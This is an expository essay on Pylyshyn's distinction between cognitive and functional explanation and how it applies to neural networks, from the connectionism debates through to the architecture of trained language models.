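# Cognitive and functional explanation in artificial neural networks

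## What is the difference between a cognitive and a functional explanation?

A cognitive explanation accounts for a regularity in behaviour by what a system represents. For example, a woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. A functional explanation accounts for a regularity by how the system is built, meaning its fixed operations and resources for handling information. For example, people forget the start of a long telephone number because short-term memory holds only a few items at once. The psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn drew this distinction for human minds and for computers that run programs on stored symbols. Artificial neural networks learn from examples instead of following a written program, and it is not obvious that the distinction applies to them.

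For some twenty years, Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with an imaginary machine. *What is Cognitive Science?* describes it as a box of unknown construction with wires coming out of it. A recorder on the wires picks up patterns of electrical activity, including single and double spikes. A double spike usually comes just before a single one. Occasionally the order reverses, but only after two long-short pairs of blips. This pattern holds over a long period. A programmer could easily write a simulation that reproduces it, but would learn almost nothing about the box by doing so.

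What the programmer lacks is the fact that the box transmits English words in Morse code. A single spike stands for *e*, a double spike for *i*, and the two long-short pairs for *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Give the box German or French words to send and the regularity disappears, though nobody has touched a wire. The box could always have produced the other order. Observers had only ever met it in the one setting where it had no occasion to. (A real box of this kind would also send "weird" and "species", which break the rule, and an engineer who went looking for an intermittent fault would be wasting time.)

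Suppose instead that the box never produced more than twenty letters a second. That limit would appear in German as well as English, so we would look for its cause in the machine. The spelling pattern needs a cognitive explanation and the speed limit a functional one, but an observer can't tell which kind each needs from a recording of the output alone.

### Levels, codes and architecture

Pylyshyn made the distinction part of a larger claim, that intelligent systems have three levels of organisation. The semantic level concerns what a system's states represent and what its goals are. The symbolic level concerns the codes it uses and the rules that transform them, leaving out what the codes mean. The physical level is that of neurons or circuits. Each level has regularities that descriptions at the other levels leave out. For example, biology explains why alcohol slows people's reactions,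 but not why an audience has gathered in a lecture room, which depends on their believing that there will be a lecture.

Pylyshyn illustrates this point with the posters that psychologists use to recruit subjects. A poster offers money to anyone who comes to a certain room at a certain time, and people come. The wording and layout can vary without limit, and the prediction that people will come still holds as long as the sentences mean the same thing to their readers. The effective posters share a meaning, and physics has no category for that. Even the strictest behaviourists, who officially reject appeals to meaning, rely on it to recruit their subjects.

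But how can a meaning cause anything? King Arthur's knights set out because they were looking for the Holy Grail, and that explanation holds whether or not the Grail existed, though a nonexistent Grail could not have caused them to leave. The standard answer in cognitive science, and Pylyshyn's, is that physical codes are the causes. For example, a machine can infer "John is married to Mary" from "John is married to Mary or to Susan" and "John is not married to Susan" using only the shape of the sentences. Given any string of the form "P or Q" and another of the form "not Q", it writes down "P". The rule does not mention John or marriage, but whenever the input sentences are true, the output sentence is true as well, so an onlooker can correctly describe the machine as working out whom John married.

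This answer depends on distinguishing content from vehicle. The content of a state is what it represents, and the vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content, such as a voltage, a mark on paper or a pattern of firing neurons. The two need not share properties. For example, the words "two miles" take up less room on a page than the words "two inches". This is easier to forget with mental images, and Pylyshyn points out in *Seeing and Visualizing* that having an image of something big is different from having a big image. Contents can also differ even when they concern the same thing in the world. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but someone who represents a point of light as the morning star may act differently from someone who represents it as the evening star. Pylyshyn divides what is here called the vehicle into the form of the code and the matter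 that realises it, because the same code can exist in quite different materials.

Codes run on a functional architecture, which consists of the system's basic operations and its ways of encoding, storing and retrieving information. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, defines it as the part of the system that is not directly altered by learning a fact, drawing a conclusion or adopting a new goal. A belief may change the architecture indirectly, for example by leading someone to take a drug, but the direct cause is then the drug's chemistry rather than the content of the belief.

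A desk calculator shows what belongs to the architecture. Pylyshyn lists nine questions about such a machine that need different kinds of answers. If someone asks why the printing is faint and irregular, the answer is electrical or mechanical and belongs to the physical level. If someone asks why the last digit of an answer is sometimes off by one from the result worked out by hand, the answer is about architecture, because the machine's registers hold only so many digits and it has some principle for dealing with the excess. The size of the registers is not quite a physical fact, since two calculators made of entirely different parts can have registers of the same size. It also stays the same whatever number a user types in.

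A third question on the list is how the calculator "knows" the logarithm of a number. Part of the answer is symbolic and describes a sequence of steps on digits. But calling the result a *logarithm* relates the machine's states to mathematical objects outside it. Engineers can test a program on only some inputs, so to prove it correct for every input, they have to describe the machine by the numbers its states represent. So one button can need explaining at two levels, and neither explanation makes the other redundant.

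David Marr proposed three levels that are probably better known, and McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, matches them with Pylyshyn's. Marr's computational level (what a device does and why) goes with the semantic, his algorithmic level with the symbolic, and his implementational level with the physical. In Marr's example, a cash register adds. It might do so on Arabic numerals, working from the right and carrying, and the digits might be positions of a ten-notch wheel or electrical states in a circuit. The match with Pylyshyn's levels is loose. Marr's top level is a theory of the task, which is the same for every cash register, whereas Pylyshyn's semantic level concerns what particular states represent, which can differ between two people who face the same task with different beliefs. Marr's scheme also has no separate level for architecture, which LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field*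 adds as a fourth. McClamrock thinks both schemes confuse two ways of moving down a level. One is to take a part to pieces, and the other is to stop describing the part by its role in a larger whole. Either can be done without the other. He also sees no reason for exactly three levels, given that a computer can run one virtual machine inside another.

The word "functional" is also ambiguous. In philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that what matters about a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* gives the example of an artificial heart, which does the work of a heart but is made of different materials. In that sense nearly everything in cognitive science is functional, including explanations that appeal to beliefs. "Functional explanation" takes a narrower sense from "functional architecture" and means an explanation by the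 operations built into a system. Psychologists want to find these operations because explaining a capacity such as memory by smaller capacities, and those by still smaller ones, would explain nothing if it went on forever. The process ends at operations so simple that physics or biology can account for them without breaking them down further, and those operations make up the architecture.

### Cognitive penetrability

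An investigator can switch languages in the code box. With a mind, the investigator can similarly change what someone believes or wants and see whether the regularity changes too. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn made this the criterion for separating a mind's fixed capacities from the knowledge it is using. Later writers usually quote the definition from his *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), where a system is cognitively penetrable if the organism's beliefs and desires can change what the system computes "in a semantically coherent way".

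Most readers of "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it" take "he" to be John. If they learn that John had been encouraging Fred to learn to read, and had promised him the book as a reward for finishing it, they take "he" to be Fred. Their language system has not changed, and the new reading follows sensibly from the new information, so the original reading must have depended on knowledge about books and gifts. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, persists when a person's beliefs change. Two equal lines look unequal when arrowheads point outwards on one and inwards on the other, and they still look unequal to a person who has just measured them.

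Pylyshyn mainly used the criterion in a long dispute about mental imagery. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and two colleagues had people memorise a map. Each subject then pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark, heard the name of another, and pressed a button on "seeing" the second landmark in the image. Subjects took longer when the two landmarks were farther apart on the map. Most researchers concluded that mental images have real spatial extent, so that places farther apart on the map are also farther apart in some inner space. This is a strong claim about the vehicle. If the mind stored the map as a set of statements, "the beach is 400 metres from the church" would be no larger than "the beach is 40 metres from the church", and there would be no inner distance to cross.

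Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon repeated the experiment with lights. By Pylyshyn's account, their subjects saw a real map with a light at each target location, and could switch the lights on and off. Whenever one came on, another went out. The subjects then imagined the same map and pressed a button when a light was on and they could "see" the lit place. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the places. Nobody had asked the subjects to imagine crossing the gap, and Pylyshyn takes this to be the point. People can cross an imagined map slowly or quickly, or hop from place to place. He argues that subjects in Kosslyn's version took longer over longer distances because they understood the task as pretending to look at a map, and they know what looking at a map is like. Pylyshyn calls this tacit knowledge, which people can use without necessarily being able to put it into words.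 Similarly, someone who is asked to imagine a full performance of the *Minute Waltz* and claims to have finished in ten seconds has not done what was asked.

Another experiment is perhaps harder for the other side to dismiss. Subjects again concentrated on one place on the imagined map and then had to give the compass direction to it from a second place. To do this, they had to shift their attention to the second place somehow, but the shift was no longer the conspicuous part of the task, and the effect of distance disappeared again.

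These results are good evidence that the imagery system does not always add time when attention moves from one imagined place to another. They are weaker evidence that people use nothing spatial when they do scan because, as Pylyshyn himself points out, a task as a whole can be penetrable even if one of its components is not. For example, a detector for the colour red would be part of the architecture if anything is, but whether people use it in a car park depends on what colour they believe their car to be. A defender of inner pictures could therefore hold that the instructions determine whether people scan, but that the medium still determines how long a scan takes.

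Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied to Pylyshyn that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation of the imagery findings, and that evidence about the brain is crucial to settling the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most experts probably still accept some form of picture theory. The criterion has held up better than either theory of images, mostly because one can accept it and still disagree about what a given experiment shows.

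The test is also more informative when a pattern changes than when it doesn't. If changing people's beliefs changes the pattern in a way that makes sense, knowledge helped produce it. If the pattern doesn't change, the cause may be architecture, or it may be a belief that is hard to change. Phobias, for example, depend on what people believe is dangerous, but telling a frightened person the facts often has no effect. An unchanged pattern also may not reveal the particular piece of architecture that a theorist proposed. People take longer to judge whether two figures are the same shape when the angle between them is greater. Pylyshyn concedes that this effect does not seem to be penetrable, but he attributes it to the demands of the comparison and the limits of working memory, and denies that it shows a picture rotating in the head.

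A more basic objection is that beliefs affect many things that nobody would call cognitive. A walker's heart races when he believes that a bear is nearby, so if sensitivity to belief were enough, the heart would count as a cognitive system. The reply relies on the requirement of coherence. In a note to his 1999 paper, Pylyshyn explains that an influence counts as rational only if characterising it requires referring to what the beliefs are about. The reasoning does not have to be good. Rules of thumb and even guesses qualify, provided that they do not transform representations in a way that is arbitrary with respect to their meaning.

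Changes in heart rate do not meet this requirement. The belief that there is a bear nearby and the belief that there is an examination at nine can both raise the pulse to 110, and nothing in the content of either belief leads to that figure. But to predict that one person will back away slowly and the other will open a textbook, one has to know what each believes. A fast pulse does prepare the body to run from a bear, but the same response occurs in the examination hall, where running is no use. The process is better described in two parts. Content explains how a walker who sees tracks in the mud comes to think of a bear and then feels afraid, while physiology explains how fear speeds up the heart. Deciding where "quasi-logical" influence (Pylyshyn's own inexact term) ends and mere causation begins is partly a matter of judgement, so the criterion is only as precise as that judgement.

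### Neural networks in outline

The thing under study in all these cases is either a person, whom everyone already describes as having beliefs, or a machine whose designer knows what its codes stand for. A neural network is neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks lacked the symbol structures that cognition requires, but it helps to know how a network works before considering their argument.

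A neural network is a large mathematical function composed of many small ones, called units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, or from the input, and produces one number, its activation. To get it, the unit multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results along with a constant *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

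Often *f* just replaces negative totals with zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 then has an activation of 1 for the inputs 1 and 0.5, and an activation of 0 for the inputs 0 and 1. Large networks have billions of weights. After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The training program makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process with more examples. The result is a list of numbers that lets the network recognise a cat, for example, without anyone having written down a rule for doing so. Researchers who want to know how the network does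 it must examine its inner workings.

Researchers look for features, which are units, directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to some property. For instance, a unit might be active when a photograph contains a wheel. A direction is a weighted combination of many units' activations, and it may correspond to a property even when no single unit does. The word "correspond" is deliberately weak. A rash corresponds to measles, but no one supposes that the rash contains a thought about measles. Calling something a feature therefore leaves open whether it represents the property.

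A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network processes these lists layer by layer and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. In the first and longest stage of training, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of existing text. They then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

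A model's context is the text it is processing at a given moment. Given "The capital of France is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris", although the answer is stored in its weights from training and does not appear in the context. If the prompt is preceded by a paragraph describing a France whose government has moved to Lyon, "Lyon" may well become the most probable continuation, even though no weight has changed. This looks much like giving the code box German words to send, and researchers have adapted Pylyshyn's test to networks along these lines. The comparison fits less well when applied to the wiring. A calculator keeps the numbers in its memory separate from the circuits that add them, but in a language model the same weights hold the fact about Paris and carry out the processing that retrieves it, and nothing in the list of numbers distinguishes the two.

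## Did the distinction apply to early neural networks?

In the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks called their approach connectionism. They held that a network's knowledge lies in its weights, and many of them concluded that a mind could do without stored symbols. Some of their admirers also expected networks to free psychology from talk of beliefs and goals. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought these admirers had misunderstood the models. They believed that the distinction between cognitive and functional explanation applied to networks as it did to any other model of the mind, and that it showed connectionists had the wrong architecture.

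### Systematicity

They define a cognitive level as one at which a system's states encode properties of the world. Connectionist models met this condition because their designers said what the units represented. For example, one network models how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that looks like a cube facing first one way and then the other. The network has a set of units for each way of seeing the cube, and each unit represents a feature of the cube seen that way. Units in the same set excite one another and inhibit units in the other set, so the network settles into one view or the other. Only the designers' labels connect the units with cubes.

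So connectionists and their "classical" opponents agreed that minds contain representations. They disagreed about the architecture that operates on those representations, and the classicists thought that minds work on structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that showing the brain is a network of neurons would not help the connectionists' case. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that pass on excitation and switch at thresholds, and it runs programs on stored symbols.

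Suppose a classical machine and a neural network both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a rule that applies to any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down P. Its expression for "A and B" contains the expression for A as a part. The network has one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activating the first activates the second. The letter A appears in both labels, but the first unit has no part that means A, and the network would run the same way with different labels. Replacing each unit with a pattern spread over many units does not change this, because a pattern can have parts that don't mean anything.

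Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. If thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought is a separate unit, a mind could have one and lack the other. It could also infer that John went to the store from a sentence naming him among two or four people who went there, but not from a sentence naming him among three.

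Systematicity is more like the code box's limit of twenty letters a second than its spelling rule. A person who is certain that Mary does not love John can still entertain the thought that she does, so a change of belief does not remove systematicity. It therefore looks like a product of architecture, and an architecture that allows systematicity without ensuring it is a poor candidate for the mind's architecture.

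A connectionist might add structure by giving the network features for roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. This works for one simple sentence at a time, but it gives "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A more specific feature, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate them, but the network would then need roughly as many features as the language has sentences. Alternatively, the builder could adopt a policy of never including a unit for one thought without a unit for its counterpart. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this policy restates the regularity, and that a theory has to include the mechanism that enforces it in nature. The only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture.

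Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionists face a dilemma. A network without structured symbols leaves systematicity unexplained, but adding those symbols makes the network a way of building a classical mind. They have no objection to such a network, but in their view it would no more replace the classical explanation than a model of molecules replaces rocks and rivers in geology.

The argument is stronger as a claim about what each architecture produces by default than about what each makes possible. A programmer could write a symbol-processing program that drops the second half of "P and Q" only when P is about John, so classical machines can have gaps too. But the programmer would have to add that restriction deliberately, whereas a network of separate units will have gaps unless something prevents them. Systematicity is also hard to dispute in people who speak a language, but the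 evidence for it in other animals is weaker. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick out a square larger than a triangle could learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square.

### Which level do networks describe?

The psychologist Donald Broadbent had already made a simpler version of the implementation charge in 1985, in an exchange that Fodor and Pylyshyn cite. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of memory in which the traces of many experiences accumulate in one set of weights. Broadbent objected that whether memories share their storage is a question about implementation, while the psychological evidence bears on Marr's computational level. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that their model belonged to the algorithmic level, where it competed with other psychological theories of how people store and retrieve information. Their reply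 has some merit, since shared storage can affect behaviour, for instance by making similar memories interfere.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, went further and proposed that networks describe a new level, which he called subconceptual. It lies below the level of words and conscious concepts but above that of neurons. States at this level have finer-grained content than words do. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland's network for forming English past tenses represents the verb "go" as a large pattern of activity. One of the features in such patterns is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describes a sequence of speech sounds. No single unit represents the verb, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many verbs.

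The past-tense network was meant to explain why many children say "went" when very young, then switch to "goed", and later go back to "went". The traditional explanation is that the child learns a general rule, "add -ed", which overrides the correct form for a time. On Smolensky's account, the child needs no such rule. The same connections serve all the verbs a child knows, and a young child knows few, most of them irregular. As the child learns many regular verbs, the connections that produce "-ed" grow strong enough to override "went", until further practice builds connections that cancel the "-ed" for this verb.

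Smolensky held that exact laws of intuitive thinking exist only for units and weights. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules approximate those laws, as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If he is right, a network does more than implement a symbolic program. When a computer runs a chess program, we can predict every move from the program without looking at the circuits. Smolensky expected that no such program exists for fluent speech or an expert's intuition, but he expected a nearly exact one for people who are consciously following rules, such as beginners in physics working through memorised steps.

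The distinction still applies to networks under this reply. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that subconceptual states are still representations, though finer-grained ones, so a theory about them is still a cognitive-level theory. Linguists had long analysed words into fine features while also believing in structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn also criticized Smolensky's test for a cognitive system, which requires it to maintain a large number of goal conditions in many different environments. Smolensky thought a river fails this test because the only condition it can maintain is flowing downhill. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that one could attribute any number of goals to the river, such as getting halfway to the sea and then covering half of the remaining distance. In their view, the river is not a cognitive system because no state representing a goal helps cause it to flow.

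The two sides differed more deeply over whether a part of a thought keeps its meaning from one thought to the next. Smolensky had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in a can, in a tree and in a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. Vaguely similar meanings would not guarantee the conclusion. They had found a real gap in the connectionist account, and Smolensky did not claim to have closed it. He wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level cognition. He described a coherent alternative to classical theory but left it to others to provide the evidence.

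Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that networks are implementations but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology, though they also objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to give networks structured representations. They distinguished two meanings of the claim that the cognitive level is autonomous. One is that a theorist can specify what happens at that level without mentioning the hardware, as one can understand a program without knowing what machine it runs on. The other is that the hardware makes no difference to what happens at the cognitive level, which everyone agrees is absurd, since hardware affects speed, reliability and the effects of damage.

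Speed alone can rule out an algorithm. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a process lasting less than a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps. One way to add two numbers, for example, is to repeatedly subtract one from the second and add one to the first. This gives the right answer, but adding a million to a million would take a million steps, and most people can do that sum in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that the hundred-step limit excludes only the absurd idea that brains and electronic computers implement their architectures in the same way. Chater and Oaksford reply that the limit would exclude many algorithms even if it were ten or a hundred times higher.

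Their example of damage raises a harder problem for separating the levels cleanly. In some networks, things with similar meanings have similar patterns of activity. When damage makes the pattern for "peach" unrecoverable, the network may settle on "apricot". The cause is physical, but the mistake makes sense only to someone who knows what the patterns represent. A classical computer could spread each symbol over many memory locations for safety, but unless its codes reflected meaning, we would have no reason to expect it to mistake one fruit for another. So the form of the vehicle can shape behaviour in ways that follow content, even when the system does not reason from that content.

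### Beliefs stored across all the weights

Explaining behaviour by what a system represents usually means citing one belief and leaving others out. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that the behaviour of some networks cannot be explained this way. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used. It therefore treats beliefs as separate states with content, any of which can be active while the others are inactive. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption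 propositional modularity.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit, with 73 weights and constants in total. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen. Many of the same weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to store many propositions. When they trained a second network on the same propositions and one more, its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular part held the extra proposition. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur caused a given answer. They also argued that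 the many possible networks that store this information share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that could make "believes that dogs have fur" a useful category for science.

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then nobody has beliefs as common sense conceives of them. They did not say whether human memory does work this way. They also assumed that storage is spread across the whole network, that the middle units have no clear meaning of their own, and that the network is a psychological theory rather than an implementation of one. Without the last assumption, separate beliefs could exist at a higher level that the network implements.

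Defenders of belief replied that a network might store propositions separately even if this is not obvious from its weights. Shared weights do not rule this out. For example, a unit that outputs the weighted sum of two inputs, with weights of 3 and 1, gives 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). Both weights contribute to each answer. Changing both weights to 2 leaves the first answer at 4 but changes the second to 0. If each answer counts as a memory, the change altered every weight but erased only one memory. Widespread differences between two sets of weights are therefore weak evidence against separate memories. The example doesn't show that larger networks have separate memories, because this unit is much simpler than the network that judged propositions and its two inputs were chosen so as not to interfere.

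One could instead identify a belief with the pattern of activity that a proposition produces in the middle units, since different propositions can produce different patterns. But the pattern disappears when the network processes another input, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. Other defenders denied that the common-sense idea of belief implies anything about architecture. When we say that Clouseau reasoned from the train, we might mean only that he would have reached the same conclusion had he known nothing about the hotel. Belief is easier to defend on this reading, but we learn less about what goes on inside Clouseau.

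Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out all explanation by content. The network accepted "cats have legs" after training on "dogs have legs" and on several properties that cats and dogs share. A natural explanation is that it treated cats as similar to dogs. This appeals to something the network learned about animals without singling out one stored proposition as the cause.

### Systematicity in current networks

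Networks have become much more systematic since 1988, though not steadily. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands and found that networks that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as well as people did. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can answer questions about "Mary loves John" as readily as about "John loves Mary", even when the names and verbs are made up.

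Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a classical architecture, so this success alone does not refute them. A network that had learned to implement one might produce the same sentences as a network that worked in some other way. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether the model's state for "John loves Mary" contains a part for John that recurs in its state for "Mary loves John", and whether later processing depends on that part. They would also need to know how exactly a symbolic description fits the network, since Smolensky expected one to fit approximately even if the network did not implement a classical architecture.

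Language models learn from text by people, who do not write in languages that have "John loves Mary" but lack "Mary loves John". The same kind of network trained on an invented language with such gaps would presumably learn the gaps. A language model's systematicity may therefore come more from what it has learned than from the operations it started with, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as evidence about architecture. Whether learned systematicity can also be evidence about architecture depends on whether a trained network's architecture includes its learned weights.

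## What is the architecture of a trained network?

When a language model writes in English, it spells "believe" and "receive" correctly, following the rule "i before e except after c". When it switches to German, it writes "Zeit" and "mein", which break the rule, and when it returns to English, it follows the rule again. The model itself does not change in between. As with Pylyshyn's code box, the pattern seems to come from what the model represents and not from its construction. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it raises a difficulty that the code box did not, because the model's knowledge of spelling is in the same weights that do its processing. It is therefore unclear what counts as the model's construction.

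The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, complicates the example. Common words are often single tokens. If "receive" is one, the model never chooses between "ie" and "ei" when it writes the word. The letters come out in the right order because they are in that order in the list of tokens that the developers compiled before training.

On Pylyshyn's definition, learning a fact does not directly alter the architecture. A language model can take in a fact in two ways. Someone can state it in the context, which leaves the weights unchanged, or developers can fine-tune the model on sentences that state it, which changes them. Whether the weights can belong to the architecture depends on which of these counts as learning.

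### Three candidates

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) places computational architecture between a system's algorithms and its hardware, and likens it to Pylyshyn's functional architecture. It consists of the organised components that process representations, such as a computer's central processor or a circuit of neurons that rescales signals. Nobody designed the circuit of neurons, so on this account an architecture can include components that no engineer put there. The chips that run a network are not its architecture, because the same network can run on different chips. That leaves three candidates for a trained network's architecture: its design, the design plus all the trained weights, and the design plus any general-purpose routines that training has produced.

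Engineers choose a network's design before training. The design includes the number of layers, the tokenizer, the context length (the largest number of tokens the model can process at once) and attention. Attention lets the model use numbers already computed for earlier tokens when it processes a later one. It gives each earlier token a share and adds up information from all of them in proportion. The design fixes this procedure, while the weights determine which tokens get large shares. If the design is the whole architecture, a model's failure to use the start of a document that exceeds its context length is architectural, like the code box's speed limit. On this view, the model's spelling, grammar and answer "Paris" are all cognitive, and training gives the model knowledge.

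Treating the design alone as the architecture fits Pylyshyn's definition well, since training doesn't change the design. But the design can do very little by itself. A network with random weights has the same design as a trained one and produces gibberish. A calculator, by contrast, can add before anyone has typed in a number. Treating everything else as knowledge would also group the ability to tell where a sentence ends with the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

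Companies usually run a finished model with its weights frozen. The weights are then as fixed during a conversation as the design is, which is a reason to count them as architecture too. On this view, only behavior that depends on the content of the context is cognitive, such as the switch to "Lyon" after a paragraph about an imaginary France. The answer "Paris", given without such a paragraph, is architectural, like the value of π in a calculator that has it built in. Fine-tuning changes the architecture, as the drug does in Pylyshyn's example.

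The comparison with a drug is strained, though, because the effect of training depends, at least to some extent, on what the training text says. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can afterwards answer a question about what Barrington directed, whereas a drug has the same effect whatever its label says.

The remaining candidate divides the weights by what they do. The standard example is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Attention heads are units within a layer that each perform attention with their own weights. Suppose a text mentions an invented person called Zorvik Blane, and "Zorvik" appears again a page later. An induction head gives a large share of its attention to whatever followed the first "Zorvik", which raises the probability of "Blane". It does the same for other repeated sequences, including ones that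 never occurred in the training text. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes induction heads as domain-general mechanisms that language models acquire in training. On this view, the induction head is architecture and "Paris" is knowledge, although training produces both and both are in the weights.

### Facts and routines

Dividing the weights in this way requires a test of which operations are general. Shea (2023) offers one in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. A step in a computation is faithful to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. It is content-specific if it is faithful only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, someone who goes straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without using the premise that dogs bark,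 takes a content-specific step. The step works because dogs bark, and it wouldn't help with reasoning about parrots. Inferring that Abe flies from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" is a non-content-specific step, because the same procedure would work for other animals and other properties.

Shea argues that a basic network trained to label pictures mostly takes content-specific steps. We cannot infer which pictures it should label "cherry" from which it should label "train", and its memory of past examples consists of many content-specific dispositions. This claim is about whole patterns of activation, which Shea takes to be what represents things. Described unit by unit, the network would look perfectly general, because each unit multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the picture shows. Shea also accepts that networks can learn general procedures. Some parts of language models,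 for example, specialise in attending to the object of a sentence, more or less regardless of which word it is.

This works as a definition of architecture (though Shea did not propose it as one) because an architecture in Pylyshyn's sense performs the same operations whatever its symbols represent. To count as architecture, a learned routine would also have to stay in place while the network learned new facts.

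Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) come close to testing both conditions in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They gave two copies of a small language model different preliminary training on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. The first copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the second on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in statements. Afterwards, both could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new country they were tested on. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form new to both, the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Quadrupling the training on the new facts left the first copy's accuracy at zero.

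Both copies had learned the capitals equally well, so they differed in how they retrieved them. Preliminary training on currencies instead of capitals still raised the score on the unseen form to 90%, and even preliminary training that gave every country the wrong capital raised it to 64%. A network can thus learn the retrieval procedure from false examples and then apply it to true ones, which makes the procedure general in something like Shea's sense. The procedure also persisted after the network learned a thousand new facts, so it meets Pylyshyn's definition about as well as anything in the weights could.

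The procedure depended on wording, however. The copy with varied training scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is" and 22.7% on "X capital:". Neither form shares a pair of adjacent tokens with any form in the preliminary training. The network had learned something broader than a list of facts but narrower than a general ability to look up capitals.

Millière thinks content-specificity in deep networks is a matter of degree and intermediate cases are normal. In a classical machine's rule for "P and Q", the slot for P works the same way whatever fills it. Networks seem to learn something similar, but their slots are regions of activation that do not always behave like separate containers. A routine may therefore work better with some contents than with others. Like people, language models are also more accurate on reasoning problems with familiar and plausible content.

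If Millière is right, no sharp line separates a network's learned routines from its stored facts. "Paris" is still near the stored-fact end of the range, and an induction head is near the routine end. But anyone who calls a learned routine architectural has to say which contents it works the same way for, which Pylyshyn never had to do for a calculator's registers.

### Miscounted letters

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". According to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the wrong number of r's for 15.25% of 7,790 words. The usual explanation is tokenization. The model receives tokens and no separate signal for each letter, so its mistakes resemble the calculator's wrong last digit. All three candidates include the tokenizer and would therefore make these errors architectural.

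Tokenization explains why a model needs to know how its tokens are spelled to count letters, but not why it lacks that knowledge or fails to use it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain one, zero and two r's, for a total of three. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the count for any string is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a model could in principle store a count for every token and add them up. A model that gets the answer wrong has either not learned how its tokens are spelled or not combined what it has learned.

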